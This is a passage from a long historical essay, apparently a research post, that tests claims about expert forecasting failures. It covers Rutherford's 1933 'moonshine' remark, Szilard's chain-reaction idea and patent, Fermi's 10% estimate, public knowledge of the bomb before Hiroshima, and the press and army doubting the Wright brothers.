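Chanute was more cautious. Introducing Wilbur's lecture, he said there was "some hope" that people would eventually fly, "for some limited purposes at least", because engines had become much lighter. Fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, but by 1901 steam engines were down to 10 and gas engines to between 12½ and 15. The engine that Wilbur thought sufficient would have weighed about 17 pounds per horsepower, and the one the Wrights built weighed about 15. So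 engine weight, which had put most engineers off the subject, was no longer an obstacle when Wilbur made his remark, and anyone who followed engine weights could have known it.

Langley and Chanute worked on flying machines, while Kelvin and Newcomb judged the field from outside. Those closest to the work weren't always more hopeful, as Wilbur's discouraged remark in 1901 shows, but a list of eminent doubters is misleading if it omits Langley, who headed the Smithsonian. The Wrights also didn't work in complete secrecy. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Wilbur presented their 1902 glides to the Chicago engineers in June 1903, and a German aeronautical journal printed translated excerpts that October, the same month as the *New York Times* editorial.

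## Whether Rutherford was wrong in 1933: the "moonshine" remark and Szilard's chain reaction

Reporters wrote down Ernest Rutherford's forecast on the day he made it, whereas Wilbur Wright's survives only in later recollections. Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, the leading centre for nuclear research. On 11 September 1933, at the British Association's annual meeting in Leicester, he reviewed 25 years of work on turning one element into another. The newspapers agreed that he had used the word "moonshine", meaning nonsense, but disagreed about what he was describing.

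### What the reports disagree about

The *New York Times* printed the most cautious version of Rutherford's remark. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes that version as saying that nobody could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". This was true in 1933 and did not rule out the use of atomic energy by 1943.

*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog *Backreaction*, reproduces a passage from the report in *The Times* of London. In it, Rutherford first discussed one method, proton collisions. He said that a single collision might release far more energy than the proton brought to it, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. He then added that anyone who looked for power "in the transformation of the atoms" was talking moonshine. Taken alone, those words cover every nuclear reaction,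 including the ones in today's power stations. Today in Science History has "these atoms" instead, which may refer only to the atoms he had just been discussing.

*Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed A. F., left out the method. It includes a "timely word of warning" that hopes of power from transmutation were "the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) presented this warning as a finding, telling readers under the words "A theory exploded" that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. It also said that the atom could be split into at least 80 constituents, perhaps a garbled version of Rutherford's mention of the eighty-odd chemical elements.

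Rutherford's firmest denial appears in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of him, where he says that we can't control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, "and I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

| Version | What Rutherford denied | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | That we can use atomic energy with present means and knowledge | Right |
| *The Times*, first part | That firing protons at atoms yields energy on average | Right |
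| *Nature* | That transmutation will be a source of power | Wrong |
| Eve's biography | That anyone is ever likely to control atomic energy commercially | Wrong |

None of the versions contains a date. Rutherford may have said all of these things in one speech and different reporters quoted different sentences. I think the cautious version is closest to his settled view, because he added similar qualifications on other occasions. In 1914 he said that controlling the rate of radioactive decay "does not at present seem at all promising", and in 1936 he again limited his doubts to "the moment".

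He also had a reminder that eminent physicists can be wrong. According to *Nature*'s report, when the British Association last met in Leicester, in 1907, Lord Kelvin was not convinced that atoms could change into other atoms at all. Rutherford had opened that discussion too.

### Why he was right about protons

Rutherford was discussing an experiment from his own laboratory. In 1932 Ernest Walton and John Cockcroft, who would later announce ZETA's neutrons, used high voltages to accelerate protons, the nuclei of hydrogen, and fired them at lithium. A proton that struck a lithium nucleus in the right way split it into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electron volts. (An electron volt is a tiny unit of energy. A proton accelerated through a million volts gains a million of them.)

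New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes the British newspaper *Reynolds's*, which announced that mankind's supply of electrical power might be multiplied 160 times. A proton accelerated through 100,000 volts would release about 170 times its own energy if it hit a nucleus, so the newspaper may have got its figure by ignoring the protons that missed.

Nearly all the protons missed. Rutherford said in 1936 that only about one in 100 million succeeded. With protons of a million volts, the energy account for one success looks like this:

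energy put in: 100 million protons × 1 million = 100 million million electron volts

energy released: 17 million electron volts

The experimenters used about six million times as much energy as they got back. Most of the protons lost their energy to the electrons in the target without reaching a nucleus.

The Associated Press asked American scientists for their opinions. Isidor Rabi and two chemists agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, called it "purely a matter of marksmanship" and planned to keep trying. H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that the discovery of fundamental principles had ended. Rutherford was right about Lawrence's method, which nobody has ever used to build a power station, but Sheldon had a better reason than Lawrence for doubting him.

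The new principle was fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938, fourteen months after Rutherford's death, so he can't have dismissed it, though some retellings imply that he did. Even *Advent calendar #23*, which defends the remark as perfectly reasonable in context, describes it as a comment on "energy-efficient nuclear fission". When people in 1933 spoke of splitting the atom, they meant experiments like Cockcroft and Walton's. Europhysics News (2011) notes that the remark is true of a single reaction and fails only for a chain reaction.

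Rutherford knew about the neutron, the particle that would make a chain reaction possible. James Chadwick had discovered it at the Cavendish in 1932, and according to *Nature*'s report of the speech, future experiments would show it to be "a very powerful weapon of research". Nuclei don't repel neutrons, but producing neutrons took energy, so bombarding nuclei with them had the same energy-balance problem.

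Fermi's group in Rome had found that slow neutrons were especially good at changing nuclei. In a public lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said this opened up new possibilities "if only a method could be found" of making these neutrons in quantity for little energy. He had correctly identified what was needed, but did not know that a chain reaction would provide it, with each reaction supplying the neutrons for the next.

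### Whether Rutherford was hiding his fears

In a 2011 paper, *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"*, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin suggests that Rutherford's later dismissals of atomic energy were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a devastating weapon. If so, Rutherford did not believe the "moonshine" remark, and it was not a failed forecast. The episode would also show that experts may have reasons to play down a technology in public.

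Rutherford did think about such weapons. Badash and colleagues report that in February 1916 he told a public meeting that scientists would like to release the energy in a pound of matter, equal to that of a hundred million pounds of coal. He hoped they would not succeed until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930, at a Royal Society function, he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclei might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this seriously and later confirmed the story to a historian. Badash and colleagues can't tell whether Rutherford was making idle conversation.

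Other statements by Rutherford are hard to reconcile with a policy of concealment. In 1903 he joked to a colleague, who published the remark, that the right detonator might set off a wave of explosions through all matter and turn the Earth into helium. A year later he wrote in his textbook that anyone who could control the decay of radioactive elements would get enormous energy from a small quantity of matter. Jenkin could answer that his theory is about later years, when the danger was more serious. But Rutherford was already discouraging such hopes in April 1914, in reply to a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs. He had little to hide then, because the war had not started and nobody had changed a nucleus by experiment.

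Two of Rutherford's other statements also count against Jenkin. In a private letter of 1922, he told a friend not to worry, because if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and added that he slept soundly. Yudkowsky and Soares later considered the same argument about the Earth on Fermi's behalf. In 1936, Rutherford told a public audience that slow neutrons were the place to look, which would have been strange if he wanted to delay the discovery. He may well have dreaded an atomic weapon, but his calculations about protons explain the dismissal without any secret policy.

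### Four decades of public argument

The Leicester speech was part of an argument that had begun soon after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light people's bicycles. By 1903 newspapers were reporting that an ounce of radium held enough energy to drive a car around the world. That year Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator.

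In the 1920s physicists could calculate the energy more exactly. Francis Aston's measurements showed that four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than the helium atom they could form, and by Einstein's equation the lost mass would be released as energy. Aston said in 1922 that transmuting the hydrogen in a pint of water would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. He was describing fusion, which no power plant runs on yet.

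Badash and colleagues collected these opinions and many others, including the following:

| Date | Who | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Certain to come, perhaps soon, perhaps after a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Will come, but after people travel to the Moon |
| 1928 | Robert Millikan, physicist | Most elements are already as stable as they can be |
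| 1934 | Albert Einstein | Fruitless to attempt, according to a newspaper headline |
| 1934 | Lev Landau, physicist | "All set" if a neutron reaction releases further neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Researchers will learn to set off explosive chain reactions |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | Becoming more remote as knowledge advances |
| January 1939 | H. C. Dickinson, US Bureau of Standards | Possible, but unattainable in practice |

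The optimists were often wrong about the method. In January 1933 Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was hopeful enough about accelerators to inspire the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". Bolton's bicycle lamps never appeared either. Haldane got the order wrong, since the first reactor ran 27 years before anyone walked on the Moon. Vernadsky's answer looks best now, partly because he gave such a wide range.

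This collection comes closer than the usual quotations to testing Yudkowsky's claim that an invention doesn't seem nearer to experts as it approaches. Badash and colleagues weren't trying to show that experts are usually wrong, and they included hopeful opinions as well as dismissals. Between 1904 and 1936, opinion didn't move steadily towards "soon". Less than seven years before Fermi's reactor ran, Bohr, one of the best nuclear physicists alive, thought the goal was receding. This supports Yudkowsky's claim, but hardly any of these people gave a date, so we can't measure whether the wait they expected was getting shorter. Also, Landau had stated the exact condition for success two years before Bohr spoke.

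Badash and colleagues conclude that only Leo Szilard seems to have considered a chain reaction seriously before 1939. Landau and Joliot-Curie saw the possibility, but Szilard tried to act on it.

### What happened at the traffic light

Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin after the Nazis came to power and was living in London in 1933. He had never worked in nuclear physics. By his own account, he had read the report of Rutherford's speech and was waiting at a red light on Southampton Row. As the light changed, he realised that if an element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know which element might do this or how to find it.

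The date of Szilard's idea is uncertain. When he told the story in 1960, he placed the British Association's meeting in August, September or October. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, explains that he left two versions. In one, he had the idea on 12 September, right after reading *The Times*. In the other, he thought about the problem for weeks in his hotel room and on walks, and found the answer in early October. Jardine finds October more plausible, partly because he remembered missing the lecture with a heavy cold, but admits that she is guessing.

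Other writers have been more definite. Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, whose opening appears online at Powell's as *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, dates the walk to Tuesday 12 September and describes a grey morning after overnight rain. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* keeps the date but moves the walk to the afternoon. In Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, Szilard is furious and throws down the newspaper. In his own 1960 account, the speech only set him pondering, though he did say, in a remark that Priceonomics quotes, that experts' declarations that something can't be done "have always irritated me". If Jardine is right, the interval that Russell's version gives as "less than twenty-four hours" was about three weeks.

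Szilard was already familiar with the idea of atomic power when he read Rutherford's speech, so Rutherford wasn't his only influence. In 1932 he had read *The World Set Free*, the novel that Rutherford had answered in 1914, though he didn't take it for a prediction at the time. Also in 1932, he told a friend that if humanity ever needed to leave the solar system, he would go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could make leaving possible.

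### What Szilard could actually build

Szilard next needed to find an element that could sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium, because its published mass suggested that its nucleus should break apart and release a neutron. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though perhaps he might in Russia. Szilard then thought of paying someone to test all 92 elements and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann to help raise £2,000, but Weizmann tried and could not get the money. Beryllium turned out to be stable. The published masses had suggested otherwise because the accepted mass of helium, which physicists used in the calculation, was wrong.

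In June 1934 Szilard filed a patent application for producing energy through a chain reaction. He arranged for it to stay secret, and the British Patent Office did not publish it until 1949. His main example was a pair of reactions that would feed each other (the numbers count the protons and neutrons in each nucleus):

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

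The second reaction supplies the double neutron (two neutrons bound together) that the first one needs, and the first supplies the neutron for the second. A complete round would release about 3.3 million electron volts, compared with about 200 million for the fission of one uranium nucleus. But physicists have never found a double neutron that stays together long enough to take part in the first reaction.

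The chain wouldn't grow either. Each round uses one double neutron and produces one, so the multiplication factor, which Fermi later had to raise above 1, could never exceed 1 in this reaction. If some of the particles escaped in each round, the chain would die out.

Szilard also suggested that beryllium might absorb one neutron and release two. The number of neutrons would double at every step, but each step uses about 1.7 million electron volts instead of releasing energy, so the neutrons would soon be too slow to continue the chain. He designed other parts of a power plant in some detail, including a heat exchanger and a turbine, but he had no fuel for it.

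Jardine says the patent clearly describes chain reactions that create explosions, but Szilard couldn't name a material that would explode this way. A physicist who read the application in 1934 could reasonably have put it aside as speculation.

That judgement may be too harsh on Szilard. In 1934 the neutron had been known for only two years, and his defenders say the idea of double neutrons was respectable because Rutherford had suggested them in the 1920 talk in which he predicted the ordinary kind. An application Szilard made in March 1934 also included a claim, which he later removed, about chains of ordinary neutrons in heavy elements, such as uranium and thorium, that could break up and release energy. He probably didn't foresee a nucleus splitting in two, but uranium was the right element. He also worked out that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, now called the critical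 mass, and later believed he had been the first to do so.

I think the defence is right about Szilard's imagination, but it doesn't show that the invention was any closer in 1934. He had patented a process without knowing how to carry it out, because it depended on particles that had not been discovered. His early work mattered because it prepared him to recognise what fission could do as soon as he heard about it.

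Whichever date is right for Szilard's walk, it produced only an idea. Fission was discovered more than five years after Rutherford's speech, and the first reactor ran on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech. The American Nuclear Society says Szilard's concept "worked the first time it was tried", which makes the path sound much shorter than it was. The two reactions he described in most detail in 1934 could not have worked.

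### Can a forecast cause its own failure?

Aird discounts the moonshine story partly because the remark seems to have provoked the discovery that refuted it. Rutherford's prediction might have proved right if he had kept quiet. He might have judged the state of physics correctly but failed to allow for the effect of his remark on Szilard, whom it irritated.

A planner could answer that it makes no difference whether Rutherford's remark provoked Szilard, because a government that relied on Rutherford would have been just as unprepared either way. The provocation may even make the example stronger. If a newcomer to nuclear physics could find the missing idea within days or weeks of reading about the remark in a newspaper, the idea must have been easy to find, and Rutherford's confidence did not reflect that.

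The idea of a chain reaction and the discovery of fission would probably both have come by 1939 without Rutherford's speech in Leicester. In 1934 Landau described the same kind of reaction as Szilard, and Joliot-Curie spoke of chain reactions in his Nobel lecture in 1935. Szilard's patent application was secret, and there is no sign that either of them got the idea from him. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found fission while trying to identify what neutrons produced in uranium, a line of research that began with Fermi's experiments in Rome. Szilard's head start may have brought the reactor forward somewhat, but Rutherford's remark did not cause most of what happened afterwards.

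Aird's objection therefore weakens the example only slightly, and the doubt about what Rutherford said weakens it more. The claim that a great physicist denied the possibility of atomic power nine years before the first reactor depends on the wording in *Nature* or in Eve's biography. The *New York Times* version shows only that a forecast based on "present knowledge" can go out of date quickly, and Rutherford would hardly have disputed that.

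Dismissals can also be partly self-fulfilling. Szilard could not raise £2,000 to test the elements in Britain, where Rutherford, the country's most respected nuclear physicist, had recently called atomic power moonshine. There is no evidence that the remark deterred funders, and Blackett's reaction suggests that money for such ideas was scarce anyway. But a systematic search would eventually have reached uranium, and if someone had recognised in 1935 that neutrons split its nuclei, Rutherford's forecast would have failed within his lifetime.

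## Whether Fermi was surprised, and who knew before Hiroshima

When Rutherford spoke of moonshine in 1933, nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split. Enrico Fermi, one of the world's leading experts on neutrons, who had just moved from Rome to Columbia University, gave his 10% in early 1939, about two weeks after news of fission reached the United States. His remark is therefore a fairer test of expert judgement than Rutherford's, provided we know what the 10% referred to.

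### What Fermi thought was 10% likely

The story comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of recordings made around 1960, about six years after Fermi's death. Szilard had realised that if fission released neutrons, it might sustain a chain reaction and lead to bombs. He wanted physicists to keep any such result from the Germans, so he asked Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, to raise this with Fermi. A few days later Rabi told him that Fermi had answered "Nuts!"

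Rabi didn't know why Fermi had said it, so he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split and that someone could then make a chain reaction. When Rabi pressed him, he put the chance at 10%. Rabi said that if a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia, he would "get excited about it".

"Nuts!" was therefore Fermi's reaction to a request for secrecy. Weart tells the story the same way in his 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*. He takes the exchange from Szilard, but also draws on letters and telegrams from 1939 that show how hard Szilard pressed other physicists to keep quiet. The online retelling from *If Anyone Builds It* skips from Szilard's idea at the traffic light in 1933 to Rabi's question, and presents "Nuts!" as Fermi's opinion of chain reactions. A reader could easily miss that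 more than five years had passed and that chemists had discovered fission in the meantime.

Yudkowsky restates Fermi's remark as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. The arithmetic is right, but the wording makes an admission of doubt sound like a denial. It also makes the remark look like a timeline. Fermi was estimating the chance that fission released neutrons, a fact of nature that nobody had yet measured and that would be the same in 1989 as in 1939.

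Yudkowsky also believes that about a year later Fermi said usable nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but he admits that he did not keep the citation. Neither Szilard's account of 1940 nor Weart's mentions such a forecast. If Fermi made this forecast, it would be better evidence for Yudkowsky than the 10% estimate, because it includes a date and was badly wrong, as the first nuclear power stations were supplying electricity by the mid-1950s. But it should not count for much until someone finds the source.

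### Was 10% a bad forecast?

Aird pointed out that one outcome can't show that Fermi's probabilities were poorly calibrated. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* replied that this hardly matters in practice, because a correct forecast worded so badly that it misleads people does as much harm as a wrong one. If experts tend to call a danger "remote" when they privately think it is 10% likely, nobody can tell from their public statements whether the danger is coming.

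The commenter is right about the word, and Rabi learned the number only because he asked. But the number itself was useful, because Rabi saw that 10% was a reason to worry as soon as he heard it.

The evidence Fermi had may have justified a higher figure. A uranium nucleus has nearly 1.6 neutrons for every proton, while stable nuclei of medium weight have only about 1.3 to 1.5. When a uranium nucleus splits, the two halves therefore have too many neutrons to be stable. Szilard says he realized immediately that some must fly off. At Berkeley, according to the physicist Luis Alvarez, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a screen, and within minutes he suggested that neutrons should come out too.

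But fission fragments lose most of their surplus neutrons by turning them into protons, and nobody knew in January 1939 whether enough would escape as free neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's 10% estimate looks low beside the reactions of Szilard and Oppenheimer, but they gave no numbers at the time, and both accounts come from later memories, which hindsight may have improved. Fermi was probably too pessimistic, though not absurdly so.

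Fermi held his famous, pessimistic estimate of 10% for only about a month. On 24 February the news agency Science Service quoted him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly a possibility. On 3 March Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, found the neutrons in a single afternoon, using radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from an inventor. Fermi's own experiment worked less well at first, but he also found them after borrowing their equipment.

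Fermi and Szilard's lasting disagreement was over what to do, which people can dispute even when they agree that the chance is 10%. Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. For Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, and for Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. George Pegram, the head of their department, handled it better when he wrote to the Navy in March. He thought an atomic explosive unlikely but said that someone had to investigate the possibility.

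Szilard had misjudged the prospects too. On 21 December 1938, after five years of looking for a chain reaction, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, which provided the way to make a chain reaction work. He cancelled his request five weeks after writing. His letter is a better example than Fermi's 10% of an insider failing to see what was coming, though writers seldom mention it.

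### What physicists had to learn before the reactor ran

Between early 1939 and 2 December 1942, physicists had to answer several questions about uranium, and their expectations rose and fell with the answers.

| Date | What they learned | Effect on expectations |
|---|---|---|
| February 1939 | Slow neutrons probably split only a rare form of uranium | A bomb looks harder to make |
| March–April 1939 | Each fission releases between two and four neutrons | A chain reaction looks possible, and governments take notice |
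| Mid-1939 | Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons | Fermi and Szilard's first design looks doubtful |
| Spring 1940 | Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | A reactor looks feasible |
| Spring 1940 | A bomb might need only kilograms of the rare form | A bomb looks feasible during the war |

The number of neutrons released by each fission mattered because many escape from the pile or enter nuclei that don't split. The Columbia group estimated about two per fission, so half of them would have to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going, which seemed barely possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published an estimate of 3.5 in April 1939, which would require only 29%. The true number is about 2.5, which requires 40%.

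The French paper was too optimistic, but it persuaded people. The British physicist George Thomson warned his government, and within days ministers were trying to secure Belgian uranium. Less than three months after Fermi's 10% estimate, British physicists thought a nuclear power source was as likely as not and an explosive far less likely, according to Badash and colleagues. In Germany, officials held a conference on uranium on 29 April.

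Niels Bohr's work on uranium-235 made a bomb look harder to build. He argued that slow neutrons split this form of uranium, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and experiments confirmed this in 1940. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which is chemically the same as uranium-235 and differs in weight by only about 1%, so separating the two is extremely difficult. In April 1939 Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that nobody could expect to separate enough, because "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb".

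A reactor could use natural uranium only if something slowed the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Szilard tried water first, and thought it would work until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium-238 would absorb more. In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite, a form of carbon, looked much better. He urged Fermi to skip the detailed measurements and start collecting tons of material.

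Fermi's reply was cool. He had also considered carbon, but had worked out only the case of a uniform mixture with uranium, which was the easiest to calculate. Szilard knew that separate lumps of uranium would do better, because neutrons slow down in the graphite between the lumps and so mostly avoid meeting uranium-238 at the speeds at which it captures them. Szilard concluded that Fermi wasn't taking the matter seriously. Fermi spent the summer on cosmic rays, and Szilard recalled that from the end of June until the following spring, nobody in the United States did a single experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium.

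The graphite had to be extremely pure, since even a trace of boron can absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction. When the government finally paid $6,000 for graphite and other materials in 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon itself absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side and the result stayed secret. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They switched to deuterium and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might have changed the course of the war.

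The largest change in expectations about a bomb came in Britain. In early 1939 Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, decided that a chain reaction was impossible because it would already have destroyed the world's deposits of uranium ore. Rutherford had once reassured a friend with much the same argument. By autumn the British government's chief scientific adviser didn't think a bomb could be made, and uranium research was close to being abandoned. Then in spring 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235, whereas earlier estimates, mostly for natural uranium, had run to tons. They also suggested how to bring the pieces together fast enough for an explosion.

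Their figure was too low, but the correct one, about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235, was still far below a ton. Frisch had gone from thinking a chain reaction impossible to designing a bomb in little more than a year. *Fermi and Szilard* recounts that the joint project to build a bomb began only late in 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant told American colleagues about the memorandum. Szilard partly blamed secrecy for the delay. The chemist Harold Urey, who was working on separating uranium-235, had orders not to discuss with him or Fermi how to prepare it in quantity. Szilard thought this was why no physicist in the United States had been able to tell the government that such a bomb was practicable.

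None of this suggests that the reactor surprised Fermi. *If Anyone Builds It* says he remained a sceptic "almost until the moment" it ran, which is hard to reconcile with how he worked. He and his team had built dozens of smaller piles, first at Columbia and then in Chicago. Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, describes the final run as a quantitative experiment in which Fermi chose every cautious step and every measurement. He stayed doubtful about a bomb for longer, and some retellings may have confused that with doubt about the reactor.

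### What newspaper readers could learn in 1939

Anyone who followed the science news in 1939 had read that atomic weapons might be possible, although Yudkowsky writes that most of the world learned of them from the headlines about Hiroshima. The *Evening Star* in Washington reported fission on its front page on 28 January, though it said the discovery had no significance yet as a practical source of power. Two weeks later the magazine *Science News Letter* told readers to ignore prophecies that the experiments might blow the world to bits. Badash and colleagues think this was the first time anyone linked fission to explosives in print.

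By the end of April physicists were arguing about bombs in front of reporters. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in Washington, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for many miles around a laboratory. Another speaker agreed that a large enough piece would "tear a very large hole in the landscape" but thought it very unlikely that anyone would make one. A week later William Laurence wrote in the *New York Times* that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would leave a crater 100 miles across. This was a wild exaggeration, and it might have led a sensible reader to dismiss the whole subject as nonsense.

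Some people took the danger seriously without exaggerating it. Just before the war, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote in the magazine *Discovery* that people usually overstate the power of new weapons but could hardly overstate this one. He thought if a bomb was possible, the United States had to build it before Germany did. In December 1939 the *New York Times* named fission the greatest discovery of the year, and a review in a leading physics journal mentioned an explosive chain reaction as late as January 1940.

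Badash and colleagues conclude that the possibility of a bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939. This is probably too strong for the public as a whole, because people don't always remember what newspapers print. Even some physicists seem not to have known. Richard Fowler, then at the University of Michigan, refused on a wartime government form to work on weapons of mass destruction, and later said he hadn't known they were possible.

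The physicists who did know mostly thought a bomb was a long way off. According to Badash and colleagues, these physicists expected the next generation to make it, if anyone did, and so gave little thought to what it would mean. It was six years away. This is better evidence than Fermi's 10% for Yudkowsky's claim about how distant inventions look, because it concerns many experts and their views on timing. But it is the historians' summary of a general attitude, and few of these physicists seem to have written down a checkable date.

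Their expectation also depended on money. In the late 1930s the American army and navy each spent at most $7 million a year on research. The bomb cost $2 billion, enough to fund both services' research at that rate for at least 140 years. Bohr was right that a bomb would take an enormous national effort. In April 1939 he didn't expect any country to make that effort, which was a forecast about politics and war as much as about physics.

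### Who knew by 1945

The open discussion ended in 1940. Szilard had tried to organise a pact of silence in early 1939, but it collapsed when the French physicists decided to publish. In June 1940, as German troops were defeating France, the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. The committee cleared the harmless ones and held back the rest. Physicists set up this censorship within a few weeks, without any order from the government.

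Later the government kept its own secrets, sometimes from very senior people. Harry Truman, who had been vice-president, learned about the bomb project only after he became president in April 1945. Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, learned that the United States was close to having an atomic bomb when Szilard told him that spring, although part of the project had been on his own campus for several years. Most of the people who worked on the bomb didn't know what they were making.

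Foreign governments were often better informed than the American public. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all had their own programmes, and Aird notes that Soviet leaders knew about both the German and the American work. They already knew of the idea of an atomic bomb, but learned from Hiroshima that the Americans had succeeded in building one and were willing to use it.

Yudkowsky is therefore right that the bomb's existence astonished most people, although newspapers had reported in 1939 that such a bomb was possible. Governments deliberately caused much of the surprise. People who had read about uranium in 1939 heard almost nothing more for five years, and some may reasonably have assumed that the idea had failed. Their surprise shows how well a wartime government can hide a project, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could have judged the bomb's progress if they had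 known the facts.

Because of secrecy, nobody told even insiders like Szilard and his colleagues in Chicago when the first test would take place in 1945. Szilard worked out that it must be close when the Army stopped them from telephoning Los Alamos, the laboratory building the bomb.

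## Why press and officials disbelieved the Wright brothers from 1903 to 1908

The American government kept the atomic bomb secret until it used one, whereas the Wright family told the press about the first powered flights within hours. Few editors were interested, and most doubters were not convinced until August 1908, nearly five years later.

### What the brothers did and what newspapers printed

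Orville's telegram about the four flights of 17 December 1903 reached Dayton at 5.25 that evening. The longest flight had lasted 59 seconds, though the telegram said 57. According to Dayton History Books, a local-history website, Orville's brother Lorin took the news to Frank Tunison, the Associated Press representative at the *Dayton Journal*, who yawned and said that 57 minutes might have been a news item. A newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, had picked up the story separately and reported a flight of three miles instead of 852 feet. Five other papers bought the story, but only three printed it the next morning.

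The brothers sent the Associated Press their own account on 5 January 1904. According to *The Decade After*, they hoped to end the fantastic rumours. That spring they began flying from a cow pasture eight miles outside Dayton. Kelly writes in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* (1940) that they invited every Dayton and Cincinnati newspaper to the first trial, and about a dozen reporters came. The engine misfired, and the wind blew at 5 miles an hour when the machine needed 11. After a long wait the brothers let it run off the end of its track, and it travelled about 60 feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, but the engine was no better, and none came back after that.

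The reporters therefore missed the progress of the next eighteen months:

| Date | Flight |
|---|---|
| 20 September 1904 | First complete circle |
| 9 November 1904 | About 3 miles in 5 minutes |
| 26 September 1905 | 11 miles in 18 minutes |
| 3 October 1905 | 15 miles in 25 minutes |
| 4 October 1905 | 21 miles in 33 minutes |
| 5 October 1905 | 24 miles in 38 minutes |

Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies elsewhere in Ohio, saw the Wrights fly their first circle. He published an account on 1 January 1905 in his own magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. Dayton History Books' *It Still Wasn't News*, a chapter of Kelly's biography, says Root also sent it to *Scientific American* with permission to reprint it. The editor replied that no copy had arrived, so Root sent another, which the editor ignored.

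Passengers on the tramline beside the pasture sometimes went to the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why it printed nothing about the flights. Years later Kelly asked Dan Kumler, who had been the paper's city editor, the same question. Kumler answered, "We just didn't believe it." Kelly thinks editors had accepted the arguments of scientists such as Simon Newcomb, who had published doubts about flight in October 1903.

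Luther Beard, the managing editor of the *Dayton Journal*, made a different mistake. He often rode the tram with the brothers and felt sorry for them. When Orville told him that one of them had flown around the field for nearly five minutes, Beard decided the flight was hardly worth the space, since Alberto Santos-Dumont had already circled the Eiffel Tower. But Santos-Dumont had done that in an airship, which gas holds up. Beard seems to have believed Orville without understanding the significance of the flight, which Orville's modesty made harder to recognize.

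### Why the armies would not buy

In January 1905 the brothers wrote to the US War Department through their congressman, reporting 105 flights in 1904 and offering either to supply machines at an agreed price or to sell what they knew. Dayton History Books' *U. S. Army Not Interested* prints the correspondence. The Board of Ordnance and Fortification answered that it could not pay for experiments, which the brothers had not asked it to do, and that their machine had evidently not reached "the stage of practical operation". Wright told Chanute that they took the reply as "a flat turndown".

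The Board had reasons to be wary. Inventors of flying machines and perpetual-motion machines wrote to it regularly, and it answered them with stock paragraphs. It had also given Samuel Langley $50,000 for the full-size machine that failed twice in 1903, and newspapers and politicians had mocked the War Department for the waste. An official who had just been through that would not have wanted to bring another flying machine to his superiors.

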